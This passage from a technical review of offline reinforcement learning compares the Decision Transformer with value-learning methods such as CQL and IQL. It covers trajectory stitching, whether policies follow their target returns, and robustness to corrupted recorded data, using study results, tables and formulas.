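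On the Pen task, by contrast, value learning struggled with good but narrow data. The 25 human demonstrations cover few states, and TD3+BC was highly unstable on them in the experiments by Brandfonbrener and colleagues. Implicit Q-Learning was more stable, but the Decision Transformer beat it. Value learning recovered with 5,000 expert trajectories. Its advantage therefore depends on data that cover many states, even if the behaviour in them is poor.

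### Removing the best trajectories

Mazes are designed to require stitching, so they don't show how much it matters in ordinary tasks. Yamagata and colleagues addressed this by removing increasingly large shares of the best trajectories from Hopper's medium-replay data. CQL generally scored higher than the best remaining trajectory, while the Decision Transformer never did. This is direct evidence that value learning can improve on poor data in a locomotion task.

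Bhargava and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the worst trajectories, but their Decision Transformer learned faster than CQL on the medium-replay data. Their result is an average over three tasks, and they used a different version of CQL from Yamagata and colleagues. Yamagata and colleagues' Decision Transformer was also unusually weak on Hopper, scoring 58.3 on the full medium-replay dataset, compared with 89.2 in Bhargava and colleagues' study. A stronger Decision Transformer might have come closer to the return of the best remaining trajectory, or even passed it.

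If return conditioning does imitate the best trajectories in the data, that would also help explain why the Decision Transformer's scores held steady as worse trajectories were added. Poor trajectories do little harm to a policy that imitates the best ones, but the policy also learns little from them.

### Relabelling returns with learned values

Researchers have proposed several ways to help return-conditioned policies stitch. Yamagata and colleagues first train CQL and then use its estimates to correct the returns-to-go before training a Decision Transformer. Working backwards through each trajectory, they replace the usual sum with

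$$\hat R_{t-1} = r_{t-1} + \max\big(\hat R_t,\; \hat V(s_t)\big)$$

*V̂*(*s<sub>t</sub>*) is CQL's estimate of the reward that a good policy could still earn from state *s<sub>t</sub>*. This estimate replaces the return-to-go only if the estimate is higher. Since CQL is designed to underestimate, a higher estimate suggests that a better policy could have earned more from that state than the recorded trajectory did.

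In the three-state task, the runs that moved from X to Z earned nothing, but CQL values Z at 1. The move from X to Z therefore gets a return-to-go of 1, and a policy with a target of 1 learns to make that move. At Z, only the good action has a return-to-go of 1. A policy that sees only the current state would now succeed every time, but a Decision Transformer would still have to ignore the unfamiliar history to succeed.

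In the three Maze2D mazes with walls, relabelling raised the Decision Transformer's average from 10.3 to 33.1 with sparse rewards and from 23.7 to 54.6 with dense ones. This closed about half the gap with CQL. On six locomotion datasets, relabelling barely changed the average, which rose from 54.0 to 54.6, while CQL averaged 72.5.

The method also suffers when CQL's value estimates are wrong. When Yamagata and colleagues delayed the rewards on the same six datasets, the ordinary Decision Transformer averaged 54.7 and the relabelled one 45.5. Most of the loss came from Walker2d's medium-replay data, where the score fell from 64.6 to 30.3 because CQL had overestimated the value of most states. Increasing CQL's penalty raised the score only to 46.9. Relabelling therefore loses much of the protection that return conditioning was supposed to offer, because bootstrapping errors can now enter the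 training data.

### Guidance from a critic

*Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) leaves the returns unchanged and adds a *critic*, a second network that predicts the average return after an action and how much that return varies. The Decision Transformer is then trained both to predict the recorded action and to choose actions for which the critic predicts at least the target return.

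On nine locomotion datasets, Wang, Yang and colleagues' guided version averaged 82.4, compared with 77.7 for their ordinary Decision Transformer. More than two thirds of the gain came from Hopper's medium data, and they tuned more settings for the guided version. On two datasets from the smallest AntMaze maze, guidance raised the scores from 61.0 and 55.0 to 71.0 on both. The CQL scores they quote are still higher, at 74.0 and 84.0.

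The critic learns from recorded returns without bootstrapping. This avoids the errors that spread through CQL's estimates, but it also limits how much the critic can help with stitching. In the three-state task, every run from X had a return of 0, so the critic would predict 0 for the move to Z and wouldn't steer the policy toward it. The critic's gains probably come from averaging the outcomes of similar actions, which doesn't join trajectories together.

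### Simulating new trajectories

Another approach is to create the missing trajectories. Zhou and colleagues train one network to predict what each action will lead to and another to imitate the behaviour policy. They use both to simulate new runs, keep only those with a predicted return above the best in the data, and train a return-conditioned policy on them. In the three-state task, some simulated runs would move from X to Z and then take the good action, because the imitated policy sometimes does each.

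They tested the method on a maze with two kinds of recorded trajectory. Some took a long detour to the goal, and others covered only the first part of the shortest route. They also tested it on three robot-arm tasks in which some trajectories showed only the first half of the task and others only the second half. The maze results are scores, and the robot-arm results are success rates as percentages:

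| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning | Simulated trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 57.2 | 34.8 | 54.0 | 91.5 |
| Pick and place | 0 | 22 | 7 | 48 |
| Closed drawer | 0 | 11 | 38 | 51 |
| Blocked drawer | 0 | 34 | 61 | 68 |

The cloned policy in the maze imitated only the top 10 per cent of trajectories. The best return in the maze data was 71.8, and only the policy trained on simulated trajectories exceeded it. The Decision Transformer never completed a robot-arm task.

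These results also weaken the case for value learning, which can stitch in theory but may not do so with a particular algorithm. CQL should have been able to stitch, but it did worse than the Decision Transformer in the maze and worse than plain cloning on both drawer tasks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a lack of Bellman completeness may be responsible, and found that larger networks did not fix the problem in the maze.

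Plain cloning probably succeeded for the same reason the small network did in the easier wall experiment. After imitating the first half of a task, it reached states from which other trajectories covered the second half.

Simulation avoids bootstrapping, but it depends on an accurate model of the environment and finds good combinations by chance. In the 20-step example, simulated runs would be as unlikely as real ones to contain more than ten rewarding actions in a row, so the method might need billions of runs. Simulated runs are much easier to produce than real ones, but the number needed would still grow exponentially with the length of the task.

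### Asking for the best return from each state

A simpler fix is to set the target at every step of the run to the highest return-to-go recorded from the current state, instead of subtracting each reward from the previous target. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose this method, called R²CSL, in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*

Liu and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the resulting policy is at least as good as a return-conditioned policy with any ordinary target found in the data. With limited data, its shortfall from the unlimited-data policy shrinks with the fourth root of the number of trajectories, as it does for ordinary return conditioning. The guarantee still requires return coverage, meaning that the best return-to-go from each state must not be too rare. The proof of the improvement assumes a deterministic environment, and they acknowledge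 that the policy may be far from optimal in a random one.

In the three-state task, the highest recorded return-to-go is 0 at X and 1 at Z. R²CSL therefore moves to Z half the time and takes the good action whenever it gets there, so its average return is 0.5. To do better, it would have to take into account the return available from Z when choosing an action at X.

Liu and colleagues provide this information in an extended version that relabels the returns-to-go. Each pass goes backwards through the trajectories, looking for a better continuation from the next state. After one pass, the move from X to Z has a return-to-go of 1, and the policy succeeds every time. For a deterministic task with *H* steps, they prove that *H* − 1 passes are enough to find the best policy that uses only recorded actions. The procedure is very close to bootstrapping, since it adds a reward to the best known return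 from the next state. Liu and colleagues distinguish it from value learning because it uses returns already found in earlier passes.

When there are too many states to look up the highest return for each one, a network has to estimate it. Liu and colleagues train the network to predict a high quantile, such as the return-to-go that 99 per cent of examples fall below. The right quantile depends on how rare the good data are. In a simulated maze where 10 per cent of the trajectories reached the goal, a quantile of 0.95 worked and 0.85 failed. When only 1 per cent reached it, 0.99 worked and 0.90 failed.

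The same pattern appears in the D4RL medium-replay data, which contain the most poor behaviour. With Emmons and colleagues' small network, the average score over the three tasks rose from 29.5 at a quantile of 0.9 to 45.6 at 0.99 and 55.7 at 0.999. Someone who keeps adding poor trajectories would have to keep raising the quantile, much as they would have to keep tightening a percentage filter.

Better targets alone improve the Decision Transformer modestly. On nine locomotion datasets, R²CSL averaged 76.5, compared with the 74.7 that Chen and colleagues reported for the Decision Transformer in 2021. A version of R²CSL that also used learned *Q*-values averaged 85.0, and QT, an earlier transformer method guided by *Q*-values, averaged 89.8.

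The difference is much larger in a medium-sized AntMaze maze. The Decision Transformer scored 0 and R²CSL scored at most 3.4. Adding learned *Q*-values raised the score to about 50, and QT reached 59.3. On this evidence, a return-conditioned policy still needs value learning to solve the mazes where stitching matters most.

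## Does the trained policy respond to the return it is asked for?

Returns-to-go can explain the Decision Transformer's tolerance of poor data only if the trained policy uses them. If it does, removing the returns should eliminate the tolerance, and changing the target return should change the policy's behaviour. Researchers have run both tests, mostly on different tasks, and the results seem to conflict.

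### Removing the returns

Bhargava and colleagues trained the same transformer on Robomimic data with and without returns. Both versions received only the current step, so their inputs differed only in the return-to-go. The table gives success rates as percentages, with an ordinary network trained by behavior cloning for comparison.

| Data | Task | Transformer with returns | Transformer without returns | Ordinary cloning |
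|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated, dense rewards | Lift | 94.0 | 68.0 | 60.0 |
| Machine-generated, dense rewards | Can | 82.4 | 44.0 | 64.0 |
| Machine-generated, sparse rewards | Lift | 96.0 | 77.9 | 65.3 |
| Machine-generated, sparse rewards | Can | 92.8 | 48.7 | 64.7 |
| Proficient operator | Can | 96.0 | 94.6 | 95.3 |
| Proficient operator | Square | 53.3 | 52.0 | 78.7 |
| Six operators | Can | 95.3 | 93.3 | 86.0 |
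| Six operators | Square | 21.3 | 18.7 | 52.7 |

Conditioning on returns raised the success rate by 18 to 44 points on the machine-generated data, but never by more than 3 points on the human demonstrations, which is little more than one attempt in an evaluation of 50. If we used the Decision Transformer's lower score of 83.2 from the main experiments, the gain for Can with sparse rewards would still be 34.5 points.

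The transformer alone gave no such advantage. Without returns, it did worse than the ordinary network on the machine-generated Can data. On Square, the ordinary network led both transformers by more than 25 points.

Conditioning on the return can help only when returns vary. Every human demonstration earns the same return, so that return is equally common after every action, and the reweighting formula gives the same policy as plain cloning. Information theory puts a limit on the benefit:

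$$I(A;G \mid S) \;\le\; H(G \mid S)$$

The left side measures how much information the return *G* gives about the action *A* in a known state *S*. The right side measures how uncertain the return is in that state. In the machine-generated Lift data, 244 of 1,500 trajectories succeed, so the uncertainty at the start of a run is about 0.64 bits. In the human data, the uncertainty is zero, so the return gives no information about the action.

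The return must also depend on the action. If one run earns more than another only because it began closer to the goal, its higher return does not help determine which action to take once the state is known.

### Changing the target

Chen and colleagues reported that target and achieved returns were correlated on every task and matched almost perfectly on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The locomotion plots all used medium-replay data, where returns vary widely.

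Later studies found a weaker response. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) tested seven targets per dataset, evenly spaced between the bottom 5 per cent and the top 5 per cent of the recorded returns. Yang and Zhang tested many more targets, in steps of 100, over a wider range from a random policy's return to an expert's, and found that the policy barely responds on HalfCheetah.

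The table gives the gap between target and achieved return in both studies, on a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100. Tanaka and colleagues averaged the absolute gap, while Yang and Zhang took the root mean square. The table also includes each team's modified version of the method.

| Data | Task | Decision Transformer, targets within the data | Return-Aligned version, same targets | Decision Transformer, targets up to expert level | Q-ALIGN version, same targets |
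|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | HalfCheetah | 36.9 | 36.3 | 29.2 | 12.4 |
| Medium | Hopper | 16.3 | 6.5 | 16.1 | 8.4 |
| Medium | Walker2d | 23.6 | 10.8 | 30.7 | 6.3 |
| Medium-replay | HalfCheetah | 7.2 | 1.8 | 30.9 | 17.8 |
| Medium-replay | Hopper | 12.2 | 4.4 | 11.4 | 10.1 |
| Medium-replay | Walker2d | 8.1 | 4.0 | 18.7 | 6.4 |
| Medium-expert | HalfCheetah | 17.0 | 10.6 | 19.8 | 1.2 |
| Medium-expert | Hopper | 12.9 | 4.8 | 16.9 | 11.7 |
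| Medium-expert | Walker2d | 17.2 | 11.0 | 18.9 | 6.8 |

A policy that ignored the target and always earned the same return would have an error of at least about 29 in either study. By that standard, the Decision Transformer responded to the target on most datasets. It failed to do so on HalfCheetah's medium data in both studies, and Yang and Zhang also found failures on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data and Walker2d's medium data. Failure on medium data is unsurprising because the trajectories earn similar returns.

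The studies' results differ most on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, where the errors are 7.2 and 30.9, probably because the ranges of targets differ. The Decision Transformer scores only about 39 on this dataset, so it can't reach most targets between 0 and 100. Over that range, a policy that matched every target up to 39 and then levelled off would have an error of about 28, barely better than the error of about 31 for a policy that always scored 39. The narrower range does distinguish these two kinds of policy, and the error of 7.2 there supports Chen and colleagues' finding that the policy follows targets within the data.

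### Why the response is often weak

Tanaka and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on medium-replay data for Ant. The policy earned far more than every target they set, and it did not slow down as the return-to-go fell. They blame the attention weights. In the first layer, the network gave most of the weight to states and very little to returns when it predicted an action. *Decision ConvFormer* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports similarly low weights on returns in Hopper's medium data. The weights must sum to one, and with a context of 20 steps, the current return-to-go is one of 59 items that share that total.

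Attention weights are an imperfect guide to what drives an action, because an item with a small weight can still have a large effect. Kim and colleagues also cite Lawson and Qureshi, who found that replacing a network's attention parameters with those learned on another locomotion task barely reduced its performance.

The history may also make the return redundant, because recent moves can reveal whether a trajectory is a good one.

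The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer removes returns from the main sequence and supplies them through two added components. In the first, each state and action attends only to returns, so attention is no longer divided between returns and other items. The second uses the return-to-go at each step to rescale and shift the vectors for that step's state and action. Across twelve datasets, including three for Ant, the average error fell from 19.5 to 10.8. On the medium-replay data, rescaling alone cut the error by about 60 per cent and the extra attention alone by about 43 per cent.

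A policy can score well without following its target closely. Kim and colleagues replaced the Decision Transformer's attention with simple filters over neighbouring steps. On the medium-replay data for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, their version had an average tracking error of 7.1, about twice the Return-Aligned version's 3.4. But the two versions' highest scores were almost identical, averaging 70.7 and 71.0, while the original Decision Transformer averaged 62.0.

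A policy that responds strongly to the target return can do worse when the target is unrealistic. In Yang and Zhang's test on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, the Return-Aligned version had an error of 50.2, compared with 30.9 for the ordinary Decision Transformer. A policy that always scored 0 would have an error of about 58, so the Return-Aligned version probably failed at many of the higher targets. The Decision Transformer may therefore be steadier partly because it responds weakly to returns it has never seen. That could matter in Bhargava and colleagues' experiment with the worst trajectories, where the targets were probably far above any return in the data.

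### Only the latest return-to-go

Wang and colleagues based their modified network, the Decoupled Decision Transformer, on the argument that only the latest return-to-go matters. A sequence of returns-to-go contains the same information as its last value and the rewards received along the way:

$$(\hat R_{t-K+1},\dots,\hat R_t) \;\Longleftrightarrow\; \hat R_t \ \text{ and } \ (r_{t-K+1},\dots,r_{t-1})$$

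For example, the sequence 3, 2, 2 is equivalent to a latest value of 2, which refers to future rewards, and past rewards of 1 and 0.

The argument assumes that past rewards add nothing useful to the past observations and actions. In the standard theory of tasks with hidden information, a learner keeps a *belief state*, the probability of each possible true state, and updates it from observations and actions alone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks break this assumption. If two rooms look identical but only one gives a reward, a past reward shows which room the robot is in. Even when the assumption holds, rewards might help a network learn to distinguish states that look almost the same.

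The assumption is reasonable for the locomotion tasks. For example, HalfCheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort, and both depend on the states and actions.

By itself, hiding the earlier returns changed the score on each of the nine locomotion datasets by at most 1.5 points. Almost half of the full version's total gain came from Hopper's medium data, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4. On the puzzle game 2048, where rewards are rare and chance plays a large part, all three versions scored 0.93.

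If returns-to-go make the Decision Transformer robust on the locomotion tasks, nearly all of that robustness must come from the latest return-to-go. Wang and colleagues' modified policy scored higher, but they didn't measure whether it also follows its target return more closely.

### Penalising the wrong order

Yang and Zhang's Q-ALIGN DT penalises the policy when a higher target leads to a worse action. It relies on a critic that estimates the value *Q(s, a)* of each action. Training the policy involves four steps:

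1. The policy predicts an action *â* using the recorded returns-to-go.
2. The program adds the same random amount δ to every return-to-go in the context, and the policy predicts a new action *â*<sup>δ</sup>.
3. The critic estimates the value of both actions. If δ is positive, the new action should be worth at least as much as the original. If δ is negative, it should be worth no more.
4. If the order is wrong, the penalty is the difference between the two values. Otherwise it is zero.

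The full loss adds this penalty, with a weight λ, to the usual prediction loss:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_t \mathbf 1[\text{wrong order}]\;\big|Q(s_t,\hat a_t^{\delta}) - Q(s_t,\hat a_t)\big|$$

Suppose the policy chooses an action worth 6, then switches to one worth 4 when the program raises the target. The penalty is 2, and training pushes the policy towards a better action for the higher target. If the program had lowered the target instead, the same switch would have brought no penalty. Because the penalty depends on the order of the two values, the critic's estimates can be inaccurate as long as they rank actions correctly.

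The critic learns by bootstrapping. Its training targets use the action the policy would choose if given a target higher than the recorded return, so it learns the value of behaviour that is better than the average in the data. The critic needed to keep learning after its initial training. When Yang and Zhang froze it at that point, the average tracking error was 23.1, slightly worse than the ordinary Decision Transformer's 21.4. At low targets, the simulated bodies often collapsed within the first few steps.

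With the critic still learning, the average error was 9.0. Yang and Zhang also added a small filter to the attention layers. The penalty alone reduced the error to 12.8, but the filter alone reduced it only to 19.3. Some of the improvement comes from reaching higher returns, which puts more of the targets within range. On HalfCheetah's medium data, Q-ALIGN's best score was 65.3, compared with 42.6 for the Decision Transformer.

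Yang and Zhang also used the target return to make HalfCheetah run at a requested speed. The test was demanding because the requested speeds, from 0 to 3, were slower than most of the behaviour in the training data. They tried 40 target returns at each end of this range to find suitable values, then interpolated between them. Q-ALIGN missed the requested speed by at most 0.7 units per step on average, while the Decision Transformer's average penalty per step was 3.8.

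Q-ALIGN shows that a return-conditioned policy can follow its target closely, but it needs value learning to do so and therefore loses the independence from bootstrapping that was supposed to protect the Decision Transformer. The critic's estimates are also less reliable when rewards are rare. Their rank correlation with actual returns was 0.94 on Hopper's medium data but only 0.36 and 0.26 on two AntMaze datasets.

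### How both tests can be right

A policy can distinguish good trajectories from bad ones without responding to small changes in the target return. Removing the returns tests only whether the policy uses them to distinguish good from bad. Robomimic's sparse-reward data has only two returns, one for success and one for failure.

The small network that Emmons and colleagues tested on Walker2d's medium-expert data behaved in this coarse way. *Waypoint Transformer* (2023) reports the same test with a transformer that receives intermediate targets. The transformer responded better than the small network to some low requested returns, but neither model could reach scores between the mediocre policy's level and the expert's.

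Yang and Zhang's result for HalfCheetah's medium-expert data fits the same pattern. A policy that scored 43 for every target closer to 43 and 92 for every target closer to 92 would have a tracking error of about 19, close to the 19.8 they measured. Other patterns could produce the same error, but a policy that ignored the target could not.

The inputs also differ between the two tests. On Robomimic, the network receives one return and one state, so it has little else to rely on besides the return and no history from which to infer the quality of the trajectory. On the locomotion tasks, it can rely on 20 steps of history as well as the return.

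The two tests broadly agree on the Atari games where both were run. Conditioning on returns nearly doubled Chen and colleagues' score on Breakout and raised it on Pong, and Tanaka and colleagues measured tracking errors of 21.8 and 20.4 on those games. On Qbert and Seaquest, conditioning on returns made no clear difference to the score, and the tracking errors were 184.1 and 42.5, worse than ignoring the target. The evidence is thin because it covers only four games and results differed greatly between training runs. Chen and colleagues also reported that targets above the best return in the data could work on Seaquest, which is hard to reconcile with Tanaka and colleagues' later result.

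To tolerate poor data, the policy only has to distinguish the good trajectories from the added poor ones. A weak response to small changes in the target return therefore doesn't refute Bhargava and colleagues' explanation unless the policy also fails to make that distinction.

Researchers could test this directly with a HalfCheetah dataset containing equal numbers of trajectories that score about 20, 40, 60 and 80. They would train one transformer with returns and an identical one without, then give the return-conditioned policy targets from 20 to 80 in small steps. If the achieved return rose steadily with the target, the policy would be responding to small differences in it. If the achieved return jumped between the four levels, the policy would be distinguishing kinds of trajectory but unable to interpolate between them. If the achieved return didn't change, the target would have no effect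 on it.

Researchers could then repeat the experiment while adding more and more trajectories that score 20. If conditioning on returns-to-go causes the robustness, the transformer without returns should get worse, while the return-conditioned one should maintain its score when the target return is 80. Running both with context lengths of 1 and 20 would show whether a longer history weakens the effect of the target return.

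## What happens when the recorded data contain errors?

Bhargava and colleagues' explanation refers to "variance in rewards", which could mean at least four things. Good and bad trajectories earn different returns. Some rewards arrive early and others late. A faulty sensor or a careless annotator can record the wrong reward. The same action can lead to different outcomes because of chance in the environment.

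Bhargava and colleagues varied the quality of the data and the timing of rewards, but they did not isolate the effects of recording errors or luck. These two need separate evidence because a recording error misreports an outcome, while luck changes the outcome itself.

### How errors add up

Independent errors in recorded rewards add up in a return-to-go, like the reward noise discussed earlier. If each error has mean zero and standard deviation σ, their total over *H* steps has standard deviation σ√*H*, which is 31.6 when σ is 1 and *H* is 1,000. An error of this size hardly matters if the returns of good and poor trajectories differ by 1,000, but it hides a difference of 30.

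It also changes what a perfect return-conditioned learner would do. Suppose a fraction *p* of the trajectories are good, the rest earn Δ less, and the user asks for the return that the good ones really earned. The sum of many errors roughly follows a normal distribution, so the share of good trajectories among those with that recorded return is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e^{-\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2 H)}}$$

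With σ equal to 1 and 1,000 steps, the formula gives these shares:

| True difference in return | Half the data are good | One trajectory in 10 is good | One in 100 is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 99% | 94% | 60% |
| 30 | 61% | 15% | 2% |

Every entry would be 100 per cent if the data contained no errors. Adding poor trajectories to data with errors harms even a perfect learner, because more poor trajectories will have inflated recorded returns that match the target.

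Summing rewards therefore does not make a method robust to errors. The 2024 overview *Reinforcement Learning* similarly explains that estimates based on whole returns have very high variance because they sum so many random rewards. However, if good behaviour earns slightly more at every step, its lead grows in proportion to *H*, while the error grows only with √*H*. Returns-to-go are therefore most informative early in a long run and least informative near its end.

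### Errors in inputs and errors in targets

The Decision Transformer receives the return as an input, whereas a value learner has to predict it. A network trained with squared error predicts the average of its targets, so random errors in the targets cancel out as data accumulate. If the errors in the recorded rewards have standard deviation σ = 1, the reward estimated from 100 examples of an action is typically off by about 0.1.

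Errors in an input don't cancel this way. With more data, the network would learn more precisely which actions go with a recorded return of 500, but the trajectories with that recorded return would still be the same mixture of good and poor, so the percentages in the table apply even with unlimited data.

In value learning, bootstrapping can instead turn the remaining errors into a bias. If two actions are equally good and each estimate is typically off by 0.1, the higher estimate is too high by 0.056 on average. Taking the higher estimate at each of 100 steps could add up to an overestimate of 5.6. With 100 times as much data, the overestimate would fall to 0.56. On this reasoning, reward errors should hurt value learning most when data are scarce.

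Both the Decision Transformer and behaviour cloning learn to predict the recorded actions, so random errors in those actions should also average out. The Decision Transformer takes earlier actions as inputs too. Every method takes states as inputs, and a value learner also uses the next state to calculate its target.

### Noisy rewards in online learning

*TD or not TD* (Amiranashvili et al., 2018) compared bootstrapping with Monte Carlo learning, which trains value estimates on the rewards that actually followed. The agents moved through a simulated maze and collected health kits. In one version, each kit earned a reward of 1. In the other, the reward was the change in the agent's health, which fell by 6 units every eighth step and rose by up to 20 with each kit. Because health could not exceed 100, a kit might add 20 units or almost none.

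With the simple reward, Monte Carlo learning and the two methods that bootstrapped after 20 steps performed within 4 per cent of one another. With the noisier reward, Monte Carlo learning stayed within 1 per cent of its earlier result, while the bootstrapping methods did significantly worse. The versions that bootstrapped after five steps declined the most.

This supports the idea that avoiding bootstrapping can help with noisy rewards, but the agents learned online and used returns as targets rather than inputs. The Monte Carlo method also summed rewards over only 32 steps, whereas a Decision Transformer's returns-to-go can cover 1,000. The method did worse with longer sums, which Amiranashvili and colleagues attribute to the sums' high variance.

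### Corrupting the record

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, tested the Decision Transformer on offline data after corrupting 30 per cent of the states, actions or rewards in separate experiments. They shifted each selected state or action by a random amount, up to one standard deviation of the data in each dimension. They replaced each selected reward with a random number between −30 and 30. They chose this wide range because offline methods tend to withstand smaller errors.

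These reward errors are large for a single step but less serious for a whole trajectory. If a Hopper run earns 3,600 over 1,000 steps, replacing 30 per cent of its rewards reduces the recorded return to about 2,520 on average, with a standard deviation of about 300. A run that earned 1,200 would have a recorded return of about 840. The gap between the two is still more than five standard deviations, so the returns still distinguish good runs from mediocre ones. Over the last ten steps, however, the standard deviation is about 30, nearly as large as the 36 that the good run earns. The errors also make it harder to choose a target return, because 3,600 is now well above almost every return in the record.

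The comparison included Robust IQL, a method that Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*. It modifies Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) by rescaling the states, limiting the influence of very large errors in the value targets, and training several value networks so that it can use one of their lower estimates.

The table shows average scores on the medium-replay data for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The small datasets contain a random 10 per cent of the trajectories.

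| Data | Errors in | Behaviour cloning | CQL | Robust IQL | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | States | 26.2 | 30.6 | 22.7 | 42.1 |
| Full | Actions | 25.0 | 25.2 | 57.8 | 52.4 |
| Full | Rewards | 28.7 | 37.2 | 60.4 | 52.3 |
| Small | States | 8.6 | 4.4 | 9.7 | 20.1 |
| Small | Actions | 8.1 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| Small | Rewards | 10.6 | 11.1 | 18.6 | 24.2 |

The Decision Transformer beat CQL in every row. Robust IQL beat the Decision Transformer on the full data when the errors were in actions or rewards, but fell behind on the small data. This fits the prediction that reward errors harm value learning less when it has more data to average over.

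The small-data results may reflect the lack of data more than the errors. On the small Hopper dataset, CQL scored about 2 whichever part of the record Xu and colleagues corrupted. The Decision Transformer's advantage also depended on the kind of data. With reward errors, it scored 45.1 and Robust IQL scored 44.6 on a 2 per cent sample of the medium data, but on a sample of expert data the Decision Transformer scored 50.2 and Robust IQL scored 52.1.

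Behaviour cloning is a useful check because it ignores rewards, so its scores with reward errors are also its scores on clean data. Errors in states or actions lower those scores by about a tenth on the full data and about a fifth on the small data. A smaller drop on the full data is what we would expect if random errors average out, but scores vary enough between training runs that the difference could be partly noise.

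Value learning also did better with more training. Xu and colleagues trained the value learners for a million steps and note that Robust IQL may need longer on the full data. Yang and colleagues trained for three million steps with the same kind of reward errors. In their tests, Robust IQL averaged 70.5, ordinary IQL 59.1 and CQL 57.6, all higher than the Decision Transformer's 52.3. But two other value-learning methods, EDAC and MSG, scored only 15.2 and 20.3, so robustness to reward errors varies greatly among value learners.

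A rough comparison of two studies suggests that reward errors lower the Decision Transformer's score less than CQL's, but that CQL still scores higher. Without added errors, Bhargava and colleagues' Decision Transformer averaged 65.2 on these datasets and their CQL averaged 78.4. Yang and colleagues' scores with reward errors were about 13 points lower for the Decision Transformer and about 21 points lower for CQL, even with longer training. The comparison is rough because the studies used different implementations.

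### Errors that don't cancel out

Xu and colleagues also tested errors designed to do harm. To corrupt an action, they searched the same one-standard-deviation range for the change that most reduced a trained network's estimate of the action's value. Averaging over many examples can't remove these errors, because they all push towards worse actions. Across nine datasets, including tasks with a robot arm and a robot hand, the Decision Transformer's average score was 38.5 with random action errors and 22.1 with harmful ones.

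The Decision Transformer did slightly better when the sign of 30 per cent of the rewards was reversed than when the errors were random, scoring 54.7 compared with 50.9. Reversing 30 per cent of the rewards leaves about 40 per cent of a trajectory's true return on average. In the Hopper example, the remaining error would be about 100 instead of 300. All the returns shrink but mostly stay in the same order, which a return-conditioned policy needs to tell good trajectories from bad.

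### Making the Decision Transformer more robust

Xu and colleagues then built the Robust Decision Transformer, which predicts rewards as well as actions and adds three techniques:

- **Embedding dropout.** During training, the program randomly sets 10 to 20 per cent of the numbers in each return, state and action vector to zero. The network then can't rely too heavily on any one feature, which might be wrong.
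- **Gaussian weighting.** Examples that the network predicts badly count for less in the loss. An example with prediction error δ has a weight of *e*<sup>−βδ²</sup>. With β equal to 1, an error of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.78 and an error of 2 gives a weight of 0.02.
- **Data correction.** Halfway through training, the program starts to look for recorded actions or rewards that differ unusually far from the network's predictions. It replaces them with the predictions and recalculates the returns-to-go if it has changed any rewards.

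Both weighting and correction rely on the assumption that a surprising example is probably wrong. This can be risky when good behaviour is rare, because an excellent action may also be surprising. In a test with action errors, 80 to 90 per cent of the actions that the program was flagging when correction began had been corrupted. But in the main experiments, Xu and colleagues corrected only the part of the record that they had corrupted, and a user with real data might not know which part that is.

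Across random and harmful errors on the nine datasets, the robust version scored 29 per cent higher than the ordinary Decision Transformer. These are the averages for random errors:

| Errors in | Decision Transformer | Robust Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| States | 46.0 | 53.6 |
| Actions | 38.5 | 56.3 |
| Rewards | 50.9 | 63.5 |

The locomotion and robot-hand datasets in this comparison were small samples. On the full locomotion data, the gain was only 9 per cent, from 48.9 to 53.3. Gaussian weighting seemed to contribute most, particularly when the rewards contained errors. Predicting rewards without the other techniques made the Decision Transformer worse when the rewards were wrong, because it then had to learn from the corrupted values.

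Later researchers have tried both repairing the data and learning from them as they are. *ADG* (2025) recovers a cleaner dataset using a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) leaves the errors in place and looks for network parameters whose performance doesn't change sharply when the parameters change slightly.

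### Returns, history or supervised training

Xu and colleagues attribute the ordinary Decision Transformer's robustness to the size of the network, the length of the history and the returns-to-go. When they varied each of these on corrupted data, larger networks did better. Returns mattered more on the locomotion tasks, while a longer history mattered more on the robot-arm tasks in a simulated kitchen. They suggest that returns are less informative in the kitchen tasks because rewards there are sparse.

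These tests measured scores on corrupted data, so they don't separate robustness from general ability. A larger network might do better on clean data too. To isolate robustness, researchers would have to compare how much each version's score drops when errors are added.

The transformer itself also seems to help. Robust IQL improved considerably, especially on the robot-hand tasks, when Xu and colleagues gave its policy the same transformer. The same change did not help UWMSG, another value-learning method.

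The evidence for supervised training comes from IQL, which doesn't use returns-to-go. IQL learns values by bootstrapping, but trains its policy to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher estimated values. Yang and colleagues kept the value learning but, instead of using imitation, trained the policy only to seek the highest estimated value. On data with errors in every part of the record, this version's score fell almost to zero, well below behaviour cloning. Changing how IQL learned its values lowered the score much less. Imitating recorded actions therefore appears to provide much of IQL's protection against errors, and the Decision Transformer also imitates recorded actions.

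Their theoretical analysis also supports imitation, within limits. It bounds the performance lost to corruption by a term that grows with √(ζ/*N*), where ζ measures the total corruption and *N* is the number of recorded steps. The term disappears with more data only if corruption grows more slowly than the dataset, which it doesn't if 30 per cent of the record is always wrong. The analysis also assumes that IQL has already learned the correct values, but reward errors would do much of their harm while it is learning them.

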